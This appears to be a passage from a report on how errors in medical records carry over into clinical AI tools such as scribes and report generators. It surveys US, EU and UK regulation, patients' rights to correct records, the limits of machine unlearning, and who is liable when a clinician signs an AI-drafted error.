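Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and ask for them again whenever the vendor updates the model. A large health system can probably insist on this, but a small hospital buying a standard package may not be able to.

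### When the FDA reviews the software

In 2016 Congress exempted clinical software from the FDA's device rules if it meets four criteria. Two of them matter most for errors inherited from training records. The software must not analyse a medical image or signal (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026), and it must let clinicians review the basis for a recommendation so that they do not rely mainly on it. A model that writes reports from CT scans analyses images, so the FDA treats it as a device. A tool that reads the chart and suggests a treatment may be exempt if it shows its reasons.

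On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 interpretation of these criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the new guidance does not specifically mention AI and that the agency issued it without seeking public comment.

Letting clinicians review the basis for a recommendation helps guard against bad reasoning, but it does little to catch errors in the record. Suppose a tool recommends a drug to prevent clots because the chart wrongly lists an old pulmonary embolism. The doctor can find the entry in a dozen notes and conclude that the recommendation is well supported. The criterion doesn't require anyone to check whether the entry is true.

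### Voluntary standards for US hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, which develops standards for medical AI. The guidance covers governance, data security, safety-event reporting and bias checks. It is not binding, according to Yoo, Ratican and colleagues in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. In June 2026 the Joint Commission added a certification in responsible AI use, which is also voluntary, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026).

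The certification assesses how a hospital governs its AI tools, not individual products, as the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman points out. A hospital with the required oversight could therefore be certified while using a model that repeats false allergies. The hospital's monitoring might catch the error, but only if it compared the model's output with something other than the chart.

### The EU's rule on errors in training data

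Article 10 of the AI Act requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for its purpose. Developers must also document where the data came from and how they prepared it.

A regulator will have to decide how much cleaning is enough. It could reasonably expect a developer to remove impossible patient weights, but hardly to have people check millions of notes by hand. Known errors that a developer leaves in place are harder cases. A company that knew its reports contained the error "basilar ganglia" and trained on them unchanged would struggle to argue that it had done its best.

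The duty was to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force. According to the National Law Review, high-risk systems in areas such as employment now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in medical devices has until 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, which gives vendors a reason to launch early.

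The Omnibus also gives developers more freedom to process sensitive data, such as health data, to detect and correct bias (Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* summarises the change). That could help them check whether a recurring error affects some groups more than others.

Many AI scribes will probably never come under Article 10, which covers high-risk AI. AI in a medical product is generally high-risk only if an outside body has to assess the product, and software that only takes notes rarely needs such an assessment.

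### AI scribes in the United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on AI scribes on 29 July 2026. Products intended only to transcribe, summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices, according to HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026), which quotes the guidance. Some scribes with other functions are medical devices. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology enabled products* does not cover the safe use of non-device products and refers readers to NHS England.

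NHS England's requirements were previously stricter. When it announced its supplier registry in October 2025, it required every supplier to have the lowest class of device status, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Latest news*. The registry now requires device registration only where it applies, along with a completed Digital Technology Assessment Criteria form, which covers matters such as clinical safety and data protection. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* describes the registry as self-certified. The change may matter less than it appears, because manufacturers of devices in the lowest class mostly declare their own compliance. Neither the old nor the current rules require an independent body to measure how often a scribe writes the wrong drug.

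Suppliers and doctors disagree about the result. techUK, which represents technology companies, welcomes the clarity (*Ambient voice technology regulation*, 2026). Anne Kinderlerer, digital health lead at the Royal College of Physicians, warns of gaps in oversight and says an error in an AI summary can have consequences "far beyond simple notetaking" (*RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*). Healthwatch England published its examples of wrong drugs and diagnoses a month after the guidance.

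### Correcting one wrong diagnosis

The man whose chart wrongly listed a pulmonary embolism could ask the hospital to correct it.

In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) gives a patient the right to request an amendment to their medical record. The hospital has 60 days to act and can take another 30 if it explains the delay in writing. It can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete, or if another organisation created the entry and can still handle the request. If it refuses, the patient can have a statement of disagreement attached to the record.

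If the hospital agrees, it must identify the affected entries and add the amendment or a link to it, but it does not have to delete the wrong entries. An AI tool that reads the old notes without the correction will therefore still find the mistaken diagnosis of embolism. The hospital must also make reasonable efforts to inform people the patient names, and others who it knows hold the information and might rely on it to his detriment. Another hospital that receives such a notice must amend its own copy.

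Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK's version of it, a patient can have inaccurate data corrected. The hospital normally has one month to respond. While it checks, the patient can ask it to restrict use of the disputed entry. The hospital must tell everyone who received the data from it about any correction or restriction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

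European law does not always require deletion either. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office advises that records should usually keep a disproved diagnosis alongside the final finding, because the original diagnosis explains the treatment the patient received. The man has a stronger case for removing his entry, because "PE" originally stood for physical examination and no doctor had diagnosed a clot.

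He still has to persuade the hospital. An old scan would help, but a patient who never had an illness often has no document that proves he didn't.

### Copies in research datasets

Corrections to a patient's record usually do not reach research data. The HIPAA right to request a correction covers records that a hospital uses to make decisions about patients, and a research copy normally is not one of them. Once a hospital has properly de-identified the data, the privacy rule no longer applies to it. The recipients also could not find a particular patient's record, because they do not know which one it is.

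Whether a correction reaches a dataset depends on how the dataset is updated. If a database reloads records from hospitals, a corrected diagnosis code may replace the wrong one. MIMIC-III is a fixed release that researchers have downloaded many times and were still using in experiments in 2026. If the Boston hospital that supplied its records corrected a chart today, those copies would not change.

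European law protects patients somewhat more. If a hospital removes names from its records but keeps a key that links them back to patients, the records are still personal data, at least for whoever holds the key, so the right to have errors corrected can still apply. But the GDPR allows countries to limit that right for research that it would seriously impair, and the UK has done so. The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous data.

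Datasets are kept fixed for a good reason: other scientists need the same data to repeat a study. A dataset's managers could keep it fixed and still report errors by publishing a dated list of corrections alongside each release. The hospital would have to send them the corrections under the dataset's own patient codes, which it could do only if it had kept the key linking those codes to its patients.

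### Can a developer remove an error from a trained model?

Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR expressly requires a developer to retrain a model when a patient corrects a record. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so regulators have to judge each case. Regulators can order a developer that used data unlawfully to delete the data or even the model. They have weaker grounds for such an order when a hospital lawfully shared a record with a wrong diagnosis.

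An error in a language model can be hard to correct in practice. In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong birth date for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block the output but could not correct the date in the model.

The reliable way to remove a record's influence is to retrain the model without it. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) proposed a method that requires less computation: split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. With 20 equal parts, deleting one patient's record means retraining only the model trained on it, which is about a twentieth of the work. A recurring error usually appears in all 20 parts, so removing it would mean retraining all 20 models.

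Other methods adjust the finished model to make the unwanted text less likely, which takes less computation but is less dependable. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that models treated this way while keeping their other abilities retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. The figure rose to 83% after the researchers rounded the models' parameters to four bits, a routine step that makes models cheaper to run. A hospital that compressed a corrected model to fit its own computers could unknowingly bring the error back.

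Removing one person's data would also do almost nothing to correct an error the model learned from its training records. If 6,000 of 10,000 training reports contain the same mistake, deleting one of them lowers the mistake's share from 60% to 59.996%, and a model that always picks the most likely wording would still make the mistake every time. The patient's right covers his own data, but the model learned the error from thousands of people's records, and none of those people can require the developer to correct it.

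A developer can correct a wrong term more simply, by replacing "basilar ganglia" in the output or by training the model further on corrected reports. Neither method works for a false allergy, because the developer would need to know which patients are really allergic.

### Who is liable when a clinician signs the error?

Suppose a model drafts a discharge summary that wrongly records that a patient had an embolism. A doctor signs it, another doctor prescribes a blood thinner, and the patient has a serious bleed. Few if any courts have decided a case like this, so lawyers have to reason from ordinary negligence and product liability law.

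**Clinicians.** A doctor who signs a note takes professional responsibility for it. In a negligence case, a court would ask whether a reasonably careful doctor would have noticed the mistake. Doctors can answer that they did not choose the software and cannot inspect its training. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates object to the MHRA's decision partly because it relies on clinicians to judge products they are not trained to assess. Checking each draft line by line against the chart could also use up the time the software was supposed to save.

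This defence is stronger for some errors than others. A doctor who has just spoken to the patient is well placed to notice that a scribe wrote the wrong drug, but one signing a summary of several hundred notes is much less likely to find that a diagnosis came from a misfiled abbreviation.

Hospitals are generally liable for the negligence of doctors they employ, though many US doctors are independent contractors. In England, NHS trusts are responsible for claims over their staff's care. A hospital can also be negligent in its own right, for example if it ignored repeated complaints about a tool. Its best argument is that it cannot find errors that only the vendor can trace. The end of the US disclosure duty strengthens that argument in one way, since hospitals will know less, but a claimant could reply that the hospital should have demanded the information in its contract.

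Vendors commonly require clinicians to review every draft, and argue that they sell a documentation aid and do not make medical decisions. If a mistaken diagnosis of embolism was already in the chart, they can also argue that their software summarised the record accurately. Their argument is much weaker when the model adds an embolism to charts that never mentioned one, because the vendor chose the training data and nobody else can search it.

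American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, which affects whether a patient has to prove that the vendor was negligent. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, an injured patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the vendor was negligent. The vendor owes the patient the same amount even if a doctor contributed to the harm, although it may be able to recover some of the money from the doctor or hospital. A doctor's signature therefore protects vendors less in the EU than it may elsewhere.

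In all these disputes, somebody has to establish whether the error came from the chart or the model. A hospital can do that only if it has kept the draft, the version of the model and the notes the model read. The hospital should be responsible for errors in its charts and the vendor for errors in its model, because each can correct its own. At present, the easiest person to identify is whoever signed or saved the note, as with the London man's false diabetes diagnosis.

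### Duties that nobody checks

The right to amend a US medical record is weakly enforced. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA and have to complain to the Department of Health and Human Services. Its civil rights office has announced dozens of settlements with providers that were slow to give patients their records, but hardly any of its announcements concern refusals to amend them.

Clinicians in the UK have a similar problem checking suppliers' claims. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a study of AI scribes available to UK clinicians, reports that clinicians lack support to verify a product's regulatory status or its claims about data. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates safety risks in England's health service, has opened an inquiry into AI scribes, according to Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026). The body can recommend changes but does not assign blame.

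Medicare, the US public insurer, actively checked the vendors in its six-state pilot of AI-assisted treatment approval. It sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors within three months, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the software had not. The agency could demand this information because it was the vendors' customer. It did not publish what it found, so hospitals and patients learned of it only through the lawsuit.
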